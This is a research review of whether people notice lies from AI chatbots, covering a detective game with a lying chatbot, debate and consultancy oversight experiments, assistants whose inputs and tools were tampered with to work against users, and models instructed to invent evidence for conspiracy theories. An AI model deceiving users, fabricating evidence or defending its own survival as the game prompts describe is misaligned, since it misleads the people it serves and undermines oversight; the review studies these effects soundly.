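Most people do not seem to consider robots incapable of lying. In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) gave 333 people in the United States a story about Ken, a hotel receptionist. Ken thinks that the manager is in her office and does not want visitors, so he tells a guest that she is not in the hotel. Some participants read that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that he was an advanced robot that could make its own decisions. When the manager was in fact in her office, 92 per cent said that Ken had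 lied, whether he was a human or a robot.

In another version the manager had gone out without Ken's knowledge, so what Ken said was accidentally true, like the prisoner's statement in Sartre's story. In this version 75 per cent of participants said the human had lied and 64 per cent said the robot had, a difference that could be due to chance. In every version roughly three quarters or more thought Ken intended to deceive the guest. Participants also blamed the robot about as much as the human.

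Participants, however, learn from the story what Ken knows and thinks, so they do not have to decide whether a robot can have beliefs. A person talking to a real chatbot gets no such information. Kneer's results show that people will call a robot's false statement a lie once they know what it knows and thinks, but they do not show whether people would suspect a lie without that information.

Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) found less agreement in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*. They gave each of 498 people one of three stories and asked whether the robot's behaviour was deceptive. People could also answer "not sure".

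| What the robot does | Yes | No | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells a woman with Alzheimer's that her dead husband will be home soon | 93 | 38 | 38 |
| Secretly films a guest while cleaning a rented house | 117 | 12 | 32 |
| Complains of soreness and low pay, though it has no feelings | 92 | 36 | 38 |

Only 55 per cent called the lie about the husband deceptive. Participants may have been reluctant to condemn a kind lie, since on average they approved of it. When Rosero and colleagues asked participants to justify what the robot did, 14 of the 169 who read this story mentioned its programming or said that a robot cannot deceive. Of the 166 who read about the robot that lied about what it is by complaining of soreness, 46 did so. Only a minority therefore seem to believe that machines cannot deceive, though the belief seems more common for lies about feelings than for lies about facts.

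Some participants held people responsible for the robot's deception. For the lie about the husband, 36 people said that a programmer or developer was also being deceptive. For the secret filming, 111 blamed the owner or manager of the house. Someone who thinks this way may see a chatbot as only a tool and still suspect that a company is using it to mislead her.

### Do people think it has a reason to?

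Experiments with games give some indirect evidence about the motives people expect a model to have. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play a guessing game in groups of three. Each player chose a number from 0 to 100, and the player whose number was closest to two thirds of the group's average won £3. A player who expects the others to choose around 50 should choose a number well below that. If she thinks the others may reason the same way, she should go lower still, and repeating this reasoning leads to zero.

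Students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 when they knew that their opponents were ChatGPT and Claude. Three students chose zero against other students, and 11 chose zero against the models. Six of the 11 said that the models would be able to reason their way to zero. Four others expected the models to cooperate by choosing zero so that everyone shared the prize, and three of them were among the students who had shown the strongest strategic reasoning. Both expectations were wrong, because the 2023 versions of the models that the students played against had each chosen 50.

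Expecting a model to cooperate is close to believing that it has no reason to lie, but this evidence that people expect cooperation is weak. It comes from four students, and the players could not send messages, so nobody could lie. Everyone also played against people first and may have learned from those games. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the one session that had begun with the same three-player game, the difference between the averages shrank from 6 points to 4.1 and was no longer statistically significant.

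People's expectations also depend on what they think they are playing against. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When Trust Collides*, had 30 people play repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. The researchers described the opponent as a human, a program following fixed rules, or a language model, though the supposed rule-following program was also a language model. The description affected most of the cooperative behaviour they measured. People do not always expect machines to be benign, and *Diplomacy* players have been heavily suspicious of opponents they knew were AIs.

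### Do people think it is accurate?

The "machine heuristic" is a rule of thumb about machines in general that people apply to a particular machine. It can be positive (machines are more objective and accurate than people) or negative (machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgments or detect emotions). In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that people might trust an AI fact-checker because it is good at spotting the typical features of fake news, or distrust the same one because weighing evidence takes a kind of judgment that machines lack.

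People do not seem to defer to a machine just because it is one. *AI Claims Authority* (Chen, Dai and Mou, 2026) compared ways of correcting misinformation and found that an AI system was less credible when it appealed to authority. Believing that a machine is accurate is also not the same as believing that it is honest. Someone who thinks a chatbot knows the right answer may assume it will give that answer, but the chatbot would also need to know the right answer to lie about it.

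A study by researchers at Penn State and the University of Georgia complicates the simple explanation that people believe chatbots because they see them as impartial, well-informed machines without motives. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person chose one sample question, received an answer containing false information, and then rated the chatbot's credibility. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports one example, in which the chatbot claimed that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

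Liao and Sundar made the assistant either more or less conversational. They also assigned each participant to one of four conditions: no check on the answer, a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, a button they could press to check it, or a button they had to press before continuing.

Participants put more trust in the more conversational version of the assistant, even though its information was false. Liao and Sundar attribute this to the negative machine heuristic, arguing that chatty replies made people less inclined to think of the assistant as a mere machine, which removed a reason to doubt it. If people believed chatbots mainly because they thought machines were accurate, making the assistant seem less like a machine should not have increased their trust.

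The evidence for the effect on trust is stronger than the evidence for its explanation. In an earlier conference abstract on the same experiment, Liao and Sundar attributed the extra trust to social presence, the feeling of being with another person. The two explanations are compatible but suggest different remedies. A designer could weaken that feeling by making the replies more impersonal, while under the other explanation, reminding users what machines are bad at might also help.

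The warning icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who pressed a button to check the answer, and nearly half of those given the choice pressed it. Those who chose to check may have been more doubtful to begin with, a problem that the compulsory button avoids. The icon result suggests that a standing notice that AI can make mistakes does little to make people suspicious, perhaps because it applies equally to every answer.

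The experiment measured trust only in false answers, so it cannot show whether a conversational style changes people's ability to tell true answers from false ones (d') or only their overall tendency to believe answers (bias). Participants also had to rate the chatbot's credibility, which, according to Levine's theory, would have prompted some of them to consider whether the answer was true.

### What each explanation predicts

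| Explanation | If nobody warns the judge | If someone warns her that the machine may lie |
|---|---|---|
| Belief is the default | She almost never suspects a lie | She catches more lies and doubts more truths, but still believes too much |
| Belief is an educated guess | She doubts a machine to the extent that she thinks machines state falsehoods | She calls about as many statements lies as the warning leads her to expect |
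| Accusing has a cost | She may have doubts that she does not voice | She accuses a machine more readily than a person |
| Machines cannot lie or have no reason to | She trusts a machine's honesty more than a person's and puts falsehoods down to error | She loses this extra trust, if she accepts the warning |
| Machines are accurate | She believes a machine most on matters of fact | She still thinks it knows the answer; a warning about errors would affect her more |
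| Conversation weakens the negative stereotype | She believes a chatty machine more than a terse one | She still favours the chatty one, unless she checks what it tells her |

Very few users of compromised assistants noticed anything wrong. Truth-default theory predicts this, but the users might also have thought that an assistant had no reason to lie. An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving unwarned people identical lies from a supposed human and from a known machine. If people believe the machine more, and a warning removes the difference, then their beliefs about machines explain part of their trust. If they believe both equally, the truth default is enough to explain it.

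None of the explanations predicts that a warning alone will raise d', because a warning gives the judge no new evidence about which statements are lies. If warned judges do separate a model's lies from its truths better, the most likely reason is that the warning led them to check facts or ask further questions.

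## Interrogating two chatbots when one is known to lie

Players of the detective game know that one of the two chatbots is allowed to lie, and they can question both before deciding which one it is. Candussio and colleagues ran the game for three days at an Italian science festival, where visitors played in Italian on a shared computer. Visitors started 467 sessions and finished 415.

### The rules of the game

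The player reads a short case file, then sees two chatbots labelled IA-1 and IA-2 (IA is the Italian abbreviation for AI). She can ask each up to four questions, in any order. Neither chatbot sees the other's questions or answers. When she runs out of questions, or thinks she knows enough, she shuts one of them down and the game reveals which was guilty.

There are two other cases besides the break-in at the university. In one, somebody sent an offensive email from the festival's account, and the suspects are chatbots that handle its communications. In the other, a villain called Omnicron stole research data while disguised as the superhero Sentinel. The player questions both, and Omnicron still claims to be Sentinel.

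The guilty chatbot may lie but does not have to, so the trick that solves the riddle of the two doors does not work here. In the riddle, one guard always lies and the other always tells the truth. A traveller can ask either guard which door the other would call safe and then take the opposite door, because the answer is always wrong. Players tried a question of this kind in about 28 sessions and were right in 57 per cent of them, no better than in the other sessions.

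Each chatbot's prompt includes a warning that the detective will permanently shut off whichever chatbot she finds guilty, and that the chatbot's survival depends on convincing her. An innocent chatbot may therefore sound as defensive as a guilty one.

### What the players achieved

Players picked the liar in 235 of the 415 sessions, or 56.6 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 52 to 61 per cent, so players did slightly better than chance.

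The players' score is almost exactly the 56 per cent expected from studies of human lies when people choose between two speakers. It corresponds to a d' of about 0.24, the same as Bond and DePaulo's mean for human lies. The match is partly luck, since the interval for d' runs from 0.07 to 0.41. That interval may also be too narrow, because it treats every session as independent even though people can play the game more than once.

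Accuracy was 59.9 per cent in the email case (147 sessions), 55.4 per cent in the university case (83) and 46.7 per cent in the superhero case (92). Candussio and colleagues suggest that the superhero case is harder because the liar keeps up a false identity as well as lying about facts. But the differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14), and the interval for the superhero case, about 37 to 57 per cent, just includes the overall average. Another 93 sessions have no case recorded. Subtracting the known results from the total gives an accuracy of about 62 per cent for these sessions, higher than in any of the three cases, so the missing labels could change the comparison.

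Asking more questions did not clearly help. Players asked 5.5 on average, and the 39 per cent who used all eight were right 56.4 per cent of the time. Accuracy was highest at six questions, but only 36 sessions ended there. Since players decided when to stop, those who found a case confusing may have asked the most, which would hide any benefit.

No style of questioning clearly helped players identify the liar. In about 65 per cent of sessions, players asked both chatbots much the same questions, which seems a sensible way to compare them. The two sets of questions overlapped only slightly more in sessions where the player was right, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

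Players who directly accused a chatbot of lying were right in 50.6 per cent of sessions, against 60.2 per cent for players who made no accusation. Candussio and colleagues suggest that the accusers had already made up their minds, and that an accusation lets the chatbot respond with a convincing denial. However, a gap this large would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time, and the researchers examined four strategies, which makes a chance finding more likely. Players may also have turned to accusations when nothing else had worked.

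Asking about specific facts, such as timestamps or access logs, did not help either. Players who did so were right 52.8 per cent of the time, compared with 59.5 per cent for those who did not, a difference that could also be due to chance. An interviewer can sometimes trap a human liar by holding back evidence, but here both chatbots have the facts in the case file, so the player has nothing to hold back.

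### The signature the players missed

The guilty chatbot asked the detective 0.36 questions per reply, against 0.12 for the innocent one. It used at least one hedging word, such as *forse* ("perhaps") or *probabilmente* ("probably"), in 29.8 per cent of its replies, against 16.6 per cent for the innocent one. It also wrote slightly less, averaging 71 words per reply to the innocent chatbot's 75.

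Candussio and colleagues then trained a logistic regression, a formula that gives each feature a weight, to predict which chatbot was guilty from these differences and the use of ellipses. They trained it on four fifths of the sessions and tested it on the rest, repeating this until they had tested it on every session. It was right 75.6 per cent of the time. The questions chatbots put back to the detective were the strongest predictor, and word count was the weakest.

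A much cruder rule, picking the chatbot that wrote fewer words, scored 60.8 per cent. Candussio and colleagues point out that even this rule beat the players, but the margin was only about 17 sessions out of 415, which could be chance. They also chose the rule after seeing that the guilty chatbot wrote less.

The larger gap, between 56.6 and 75.6 per cent, is real. The researchers take it to mean that the guilty chatbot's style gave it away while players were probing what it said. There are several reasons to doubt that players missed a clue they could have used.

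The formula had an advantage over the players because it learned from about 330 sessions labelled with the right answer, while a festival visitor typically started with none. When a chatbot answered her question with another question, she could not know whether it was being evasive or just chatty. She would have had to work out what such signs meant from a single conversation with each suspect. The tests on unseen sessions show that the formula had not merely memorised its examples, but those sessions used the same model, cases and prompts as the ones it learned from.

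The signature may also come from the prompts rather than from lying. In all three cases, the guilty chatbot has instructions to "divert" when the detective asks about the crime, and asking a question back is an obvious way to do so. The innocent chatbot has instructions to explain any omission, which lengthens its answers. A model that lied on its own initiative, without such instructions, might not deflect this way.

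Even a player who knew which signs to look for would often have seen few of them, because each chatbot averaged fewer than three replies per session. If hedging in one reply is independent of hedging in the next, a guilty chatbot that gives three replies will not hedge at all in about a third of sessions. Players are also unlikely to notice a difference of four words in seventy-five.

It is also unclear whether players ignored the signature, because Candussio and colleagues report how the features relate to guilt but not to the players' verdicts. Players may have treated the guilty chatbot's deflections as evidence against it, then lost the advantage by also relying on cues unrelated to guilt. Applying the lens model that Hartwig and Bond used would show which happened, and the saved transcripts should contain the necessary data.

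Both the people and the formula performed about as well in this game as they do with human speakers, which makes the result look less surprising. A score of 75.6 per cent on pairs corresponds to a d' of about 1, or roughly 69 per cent on single statements. Formulas that combine several cues achieve about the same accuracy with human liars.

### Questioning a single adviser

Researchers studying how people could supervise AI systems more knowledgeable than themselves have tested a similar skill. In a condition called consultancy, they assign a model one of two answers to a question and tell it to argue for that answer, which is false about half the time. A human judge questions the model and then chooses an answer. Unlike the guilty chatbot, which was only permitted to mislead, a model assigned the false answer is instructed to do so.

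The judge's score in these studies depends partly on what she already knows, because someone who knows the answer can reject a false one without noticing anything suspicious about the adviser. The useful comparison is therefore with people's accuracy before the conversation, or without it.

The earliest results suggested that models were poor liars. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested judges with questions about science fiction stories they had not read. The adviser could quote from the story, and the software marked genuine quotations. Judges were right in 80 per cent of sessions with GPT-4, and did better when it argued for the false answer (87 per cent) than for the true one (74 per cent). Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 lied clumsily enough for judges to notice, while judges remained somewhat suspicious of an honest adviser.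 Human advisers, many of them student debaters, were better at deceiving the judge and succeeded 40 per cent of the time.

Later models have been much more successful. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz for money while chatting with a partner that argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The instructions warned them only that the partner might be a person or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful". In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o argued for or against claims about COVID-19 to 68 judges, half of whom were sceptical of mainstream views about the disease.

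| Adviser | Right before or without advice | Right when the adviser argued for the false answer | Right when it argued for the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | about 50% | 87% | 74% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Liu and colleagues) | 70% | 55% | 82% |
| DeepSeek v3 (Liu and colleagues) | 75% | 58% | 84% |
| GPT-4o (Rahman and colleagues) | 61% | 37% | 84% |

GPT-4o had the largest effect in the table. About 61 per cent of judges had the right answer before the conversation, but only 37 per cent did after hearing GPT-4o argue for the wrong one.

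We can calculate d' from these figures by counting each rejection of the adviser's answer as a judgment that it was a lie. In the GPT-4o study, before the adviser said anything, judges disagreed with 61 per cent of the false answers and 38 per cent of the true ones, which gives a d' of 0.58. After the conversation, they rejected 37 per cent of the false answers and 16 per cent of the true ones, for a d' of 0.67. The conversation made judges much more willing to accept the adviser's answers but barely improved their ability to tell true answers from false ones.

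The quiz results also give no sign that talking to the model helped people work out when it was misleading them. People's d' was about 1.06 both with Claude and alone. In the DeepSeek comparison, it was about 1.17 with the model and 1.37 alone. These figures are rough because they pool results across people and across questions of differing difficulty.

Repeated exposure may help a little. Over the ten questions, acceptance of Claude's false answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, with no significant fall for its true answers. Liu and colleagues also found that after a quiz taker stayed at least 80 per cent confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, agreement with Claude dropped from 73 to 61 per cent. The same experience with a human partner made no difference, so the drop is probably not just due to well-informed people being harder to persuade.

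The most recent test, by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the model argued about scientific topics that few people know well, such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. Judges were right 51 per cent of the time before questioning it and 49 per cent afterwards. They moved away from the right answer about as often as towards it, since 18 of the 41 who began with the right answer abandoned it and 16 of the 39 who began with the wrong one switched to the right one. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100.

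### Adding an honest opponent

In the debate condition, a second model argues for the other answer. As in the detective game, the judge has to decide which of two speakers to believe, but in the debate each speaker can read and challenge what the other has said.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) reported the best results in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used story questions like those of Michael and colleagues, a version of GPT-4-Turbo set up to argue persuasively, and 21 judges whom they had trained and selected. Without help, people answered 60 per cent of the questions correctly.

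| Study | Model | Accuracy with one adviser | Accuracy with two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 58% |

The tasks changed along with the models, so the decline in human accuracy across the table may not be due to better models. The judges in the first two studies had practice and could rely on verified quotations from the story. The last two studies recruited judges online, and Claude Opus 4.5 had no verified source to quote from.

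An opponent helped in three of the four studies. The exception used GPT-4, which often reused quotations and did little to answer its opponent's arguments. Michael and colleagues found that with people in both roles, accuracy was 84 per cent with debate and 74 per cent with a single adviser.

The 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 is not clearly above chance with 92 judges. The rise from their initial 41 per cent is weak evidence that the debate helped, because guessing at random would also have raised their score. But 19 of the 54 judges who began with the wrong answer changed it, compared with 4 of the 38 who began with the right one, which suggests a real benefit. A single adviser had produced no such difference.

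Khan and colleagues read every session in which a judge chose wrongly. In 74 per cent of those with a single adviser, the main problem was that the judge could not get a dishonest model to reveal the evidence against its answer. Only 14 per cent involved a judge who agreed with the model without plausible evidence. When no contrary evidence appears, the judge cannot tell whether the adviser is hiding it or there is none. A second adviser arguing for the opposite answer removes much of this difficulty because it has a reason to present the evidence the first leaves out.

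Letting the judge question the debaters made no difference to her accuracy, even though she could ask about whatever she was unsure of. Similarly, players in the detective game who asked more questions did no better.

The verified quotations probably matter more than the number of speakers. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a model defending the false answer could make up a different version of the story, and a judge who had not read the original could not tell. The detective has this problem with both chatbots, since neither can prove where it was at 9:30 that evening.

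## Users who have not been warned: false facts from assistants

Judges in a debate experiment know that one of the debaters is wrong, and players of the detective game know that one chatbot may be lying. People who ask an assistant to shortlist job candidates or explain a news headline are not warned of this, and nobody asks them whether the assistant is honest.

### Noticing a lie and judging one

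A person asked to judge a statement only has to choose between "true" and "false". A user who has not been warned must first think to ask whether the statement is true, while she is busy with something else, and she may fail to do so however good her judgement is. If she considered the truth of one reply in ten, and then recognised 47 per cent of lies, the average rate for people judging human speakers, she would catch about 5 per cent of the lies she received.

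Clare (2019), in *Documenting the Truth-Default*, found that people seldom assess truthfulness unless someone prompts them. To avoid prompting them, researchers can ask afterwards whether anything seemed odd, or have people list their thoughts about a message and count how many concern its truth.

Most experiments with language models measure whether people accept the falsehood, which is easier to measure than whether they detect it. Acceptance is only indirect evidence about detection. A user may accept a false answer because she never doubted it, because she doubted it but had no better source, or because she already believed it.

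Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant's slant affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Adopting the assistant's view was not a failure to detect a lie, because a view about social media is an opinion rather than a false fact.

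### Assistants turned against their users

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a test of whether users notice a problem without being warned. In the study, 303 people each did three of nine realistic tasks with an assistant, such as choosing the best candidate from a set of CVs, preparing a medical report or comparing ways to travel. In every task, the researchers had tampered with the material the assistant read, the information it stored or the tools it used, so that the assistant worked against the user. For example, it might favour the wrong candidate or overstate the price of a rival travel company.

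A questionnaire later asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the assistant's output. Li and colleagues counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. One group's only warning was a message at the start of the session, which only 24 per cent of them noticed. In this group, 8.6 per cent noticed a problem with the output by this measure, and only 2.7 per cent correctly described what had gone wrong.

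Li and colleagues present the 8.6 per cent as a share of participants, but the numbers in their tables fit only a share of tasks. The tables list 183 people in this group, who did three tasks each and noticed something in 47 of the 549 tasks. Detection looks more common when people are counted instead. Across all the groups, including those who saw stronger warnings, 85 of the 303 participants noticed something at least once. The group sizes are also puzzling, because the paper describes three groups of about 100.

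Every task contained an attack, so we cannot tell from this experiment how often people would have found something odd in an honest assistant's work. Without that false-alarm rate we cannot calculate d', and some of the 47 may have been uneasy about something unrelated to the attack.

Some of the attacks did not involve lies either. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, call deception strategic when a system that can produce true output produces false output because its instructions or rewards favour it. An assistant that obeys a hidden instruction to inflate a price fits this description, but one that recommends harmful software because somebody planted bad advice in its reference material is better described as making an error. In other tasks the harm was an action, such as passing on private information. The study therefore measures whether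 people notice that an assistant has gone wrong, whether or not it lied.

Technical expertise did not help people notice the attacks. Those with advanced computing or coding experience noticed 6.8 per cent, compared with 9.6 per cent for everyone else. When the assistant recommended a software package, none of the experts noticed a problem, compared with 8.1 per cent of the others. When it assessed a job applicant's code, the figures were 9.1 and 13.5 per cent. Li and colleagues suggest that experts examined the quality of what the assistant produced but assumed that the assistant itself had worked properly.

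That may be right, but the evidence that experts do worse is weak. Overall, experts noticed 14 attacks in 207 tasks and the others noticed 33 in 342, and a gap that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The evidence that more educated participants do worse is stronger. Those with a master's degree or doctorate noticed 4.6 per cent of attacks, while those with less education noticed 10.7 per cent (p = 0.003).

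Li and colleagues also describe a gap between awareness and action. Participants rated the attack on the medical report as the most serious of the nine, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed it only 7.3 per cent of the time. This comparison is weaker evidence of a gap than it appears, because the sample questionnaire reveals the manipulation before asking how serious such an attack would be. Participants who then rated the danger as serious may not have had it in mind while they were working.

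The survey that participants took beforehand is better evidence of a gap. About 76 per cent said that they often check what AI systems produce, and about 75 per cent felt confident that they could spot problems. But those who said they often check noticed 8.3 per cent of attacks, compared with 8.2 per cent for the others, and confident participants did no better than unconfident ones. One participant who missed the attacks put it down to being "more focused on solving problems".

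People who reported little trust in the assistant's output during a task noticed attacks far more often (23 per cent, against 7 per cent for those with more trust). Distrust may have helped them notice, but they reported their trust after seeing the output, so noticing something wrong may instead have caused the distrust.

### Wrong answers in a quiz

The quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues measures acceptance more clearly because it included people who answered the same questions alone. Another group of quiz takers chatted with a human persuader instead of Claude. These persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for, whether it was right or wrong.

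Quiz takers were right 62 per cent of the time when a human argued for the wrong answer, 7 points more often than with Claude, and 78 per cent of the time when a human argued for the right answer, 4 points less often than with Claude. Quiz takers' d' with a human partner was 1.09, almost the same as with Claude or alone. Claude's advantage over the paid humans was therefore that people agreed with it more often, whichever answer it supported.

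The solo group also shows that a raw acceptance rate can overstate how often an assistant deceives people. People chose the wrong answer about 45 per cent of the time when Claude argued for it and 30 per cent of the time when they worked alone, so about two thirds of the errors would have happened without Claude.

Some quiz takers went along with Claude on only one question in ten, and others on all of them. Someone who agreed every time may have been gullible, or may have decided that their partner probably knew more about trivia. Quiz takers were not asked whether they thought their partner was lying.

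### False explanations of headlines

A model can also mislead by giving reasons for a false claim. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, asked 1,192 people to rate 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Some people rated news headlines and others rated trivia. After each rating, an AI system labelled the statement true or false, and the participant could change the rating. About half of the labels were deliberately wrong. Some participants saw only the label, while others also saw a reason for it written by GPT-3. Participants learned only at the end that the system had sometimes deceived them.

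A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding a false explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72 points.

False explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that falsehoods may be more novel or stir more emotion. The difference may also come from the rating scale, since someone who correctly rates a true headline 4 can move only one point further towards the truth but three points away from it. The researchers had not registered this comparison in advance.

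The trivia results deserve less weight. Danry and colleagues illustrate their method with the statement "The black box in a plane is black", which they list as true, and a deceptive explanation that the box is bright orange. Flight recorders are orange, so the explanation they call deceptive is correct. The published version of the study, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), covers only the 589 people who judged headlines.

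Neither reflective thinking nor self-rated knowledge clearly protected people. Participants who did well on a short test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were not significantly less affected by wrong labels or false explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a false explanation. Danry and colleagues suspect overconfidence, but participants rated their knowledge after reading the explanation, so a convincing explanation may have made them feel well informed.

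People believed false headlines less (by 0.35 points) when the explanation's logic was faulty, meaning that its conclusion would not follow even if every word in it were true. For true headlines that the system called false, the effect was similar in size but could have been due to chance.

### Conversations about conspiracy theories

The largest of these studies, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. People named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. Only those who answered between 25 and 75 took part. Each participant then had a conversation with a model instructed to argue either for the theory or against it. An automated fact-check classed 91 per cent of the theories as false and 2 per cent as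 true.

The model's instructions allowed it to invent evidence in every experiment except the one where it was told to be accurate, so its false claims in the others were instructed lies. Participants knew that they were talking to an AI. The consent form gave a general warning that information in the study might not be accurate, but nothing told participants that this particular model might be misleading them.

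| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Share of its supporting claims that were false | Change in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | 26.5% | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | 22.8% | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | 5.9% | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% | −25.3 |

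GPT-4o was as persuasive arguing for a theory as arguing against it, unless it had to be accurate. The fourth experiment also tested GPT-5.2, which mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them. Belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

There is little sign that the models that invented more evidence were less persuasive, as we would expect if people could tell invented evidence from real evidence. Grok's share of false claims was twice Claude's, yet it was almost as persuasive. However, Gemini had the highest share of false claims and was less persuasive than either, and the models also differ in other ways. One finding suggests that the truth has some advantage. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for it.

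People also liked the misleading model better. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments as stronger (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5), said it gave them more new information (6.15 against 5.14 out of 10), and found it more collaborative. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after the misleading one (0.52 against 0.37 points on a seven-point scale). Costello and colleagues point out that participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the misleading model agreed with them while the honest one contradicted them.

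The closest thing to a measure of detection is the rating of how biased the model seemed. People rated the two almost identically, even though one was instructed to make the best possible case for a theory that was nearly always false. This doesn't show that nobody suspected a lie, because a person can think a speaker unbiased and still doubt a particular claim.

In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. After a model had argued against the theory, the share who would post something supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude or Grok had argued for it, that share rose by less than 9 points, which could have been due to chance, although belief rose by more than 20 points on the scale. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about sharing claims that may be false. If so, some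 participants whose belief rose still had doubts that their ratings did not show.

Frequent AI users changed their beliefs less, and people who trusted AI changed theirs more, whether the model argued for the theory or against it. Resisting persuasion by honest and dishonest models alike amounts to a higher threshold for belief rather than a better ability to detect lies (a higher d').

### Correction, and an instruction to be accurate

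After the misleading conversation, participants learned that the AI might have used false or fabricated information. A fresh copy of GPT-4o then rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points lower than before the misleading conversation. One participant began 49 per cent confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. That confidence rose to 99 per cent after standard GPT-4o argued for the claim with invented evidence, then fell to 10 per cent after the correction. However, participants received the correction immediately, and a misled user outside a laboratory may never receive one.

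Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two thirds, but hardly changed its ability to argue against them. Part of the reduction came from the approximately 15 per cent of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory at all, and belief fell by 14 points. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64 per cent of that of standard GPT-4o.

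It managed this mostly with true statements, by picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Mary did the same when she answered a question about Valentino by mentioning his illness. Even in the experiments that allowed lying, most of GPT-4o's claims were accurate, and its most accurate conversations still moved people's beliefs by about 11 points. A rise in belief therefore doesn't show that a person missed a lie, because some conversations may have contained hardly any.

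### Default belief or lack of knowledge

According to truth-default theory, people believed the models because nothing prompted them to consider whether the statements were true. Another possible explanation is that they considered it but couldn't tell. Costello and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, arguing that people cannot check facts in the middle of a conversation. A prompt to be suspicious should help if people believe by default, but if they lack knowledge, they need information or a way to get it.

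The quiz and the headline experiment show that default belief cannot be the whole explanation. The models misled people rating headlines, who were already thinking about whether each headline was true. They also misled quiz takers, who could earn money for correct answers and knew that their partner's input might not help. The quiz takers had little chance to check that input, since the rules excluded anyone who searched the web.

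People did check claims when they had something to check them against. They gave less credence to explanations that did not support their conclusions, a flaw readers can see without knowing any facts about the subject. Quiz takers who had confidently resisted a wrong answer from DeepSeek v3 also became warier of it, and their agreement with it dropped from 67 to 57 per cent. Others became warier of Claude in the same way. This suggests that knowing one answer gave people a reason to doubt the next, about which they may have known nothing.

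Most participants in Li and colleagues' study noticed nothing wrong even though they had material they could have checked, such as the candidates' CVs, so ignorance does not fully explain why they missed the false facts. Some participants saw an alert that interrupted the work when the assistant's output looked suspicious. The alert raised the share who noticed something from 6 to 40 per cent for cover letters and from 10 to 50 per cent for web searches. For travel and email, where checking took more effort, the share rose only to 15 per cent, from 8 and 9 per cent respectively. These results suggest that detection depended both on having a reason to doubt the assistant and on how easily its output could be checked.

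This is the best evidence that both explanations are partly right, but the sample was small. The percentages suggest about 20 people per task. The alert also told people where to look, so it gave them information as well as a reason for suspicion. The correction in the conspiracy experiments has the same problem, because participants learned that the model might have deceived them and then heard the facts. To separate the effects of suspicion and information, an experimenter could tell some participants only that the model may have lied and give others only the correct facts.

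## Lies about intentions, values and identity

An agent's plans, loyalties and identity are harder to check than a date or a price. The most detailed evidence on lies about intentions comes from the game *Diplomacy*, where players negotiate and then submit their moves, so a broken promise soon becomes visible.

### Promises in *Diplomacy*

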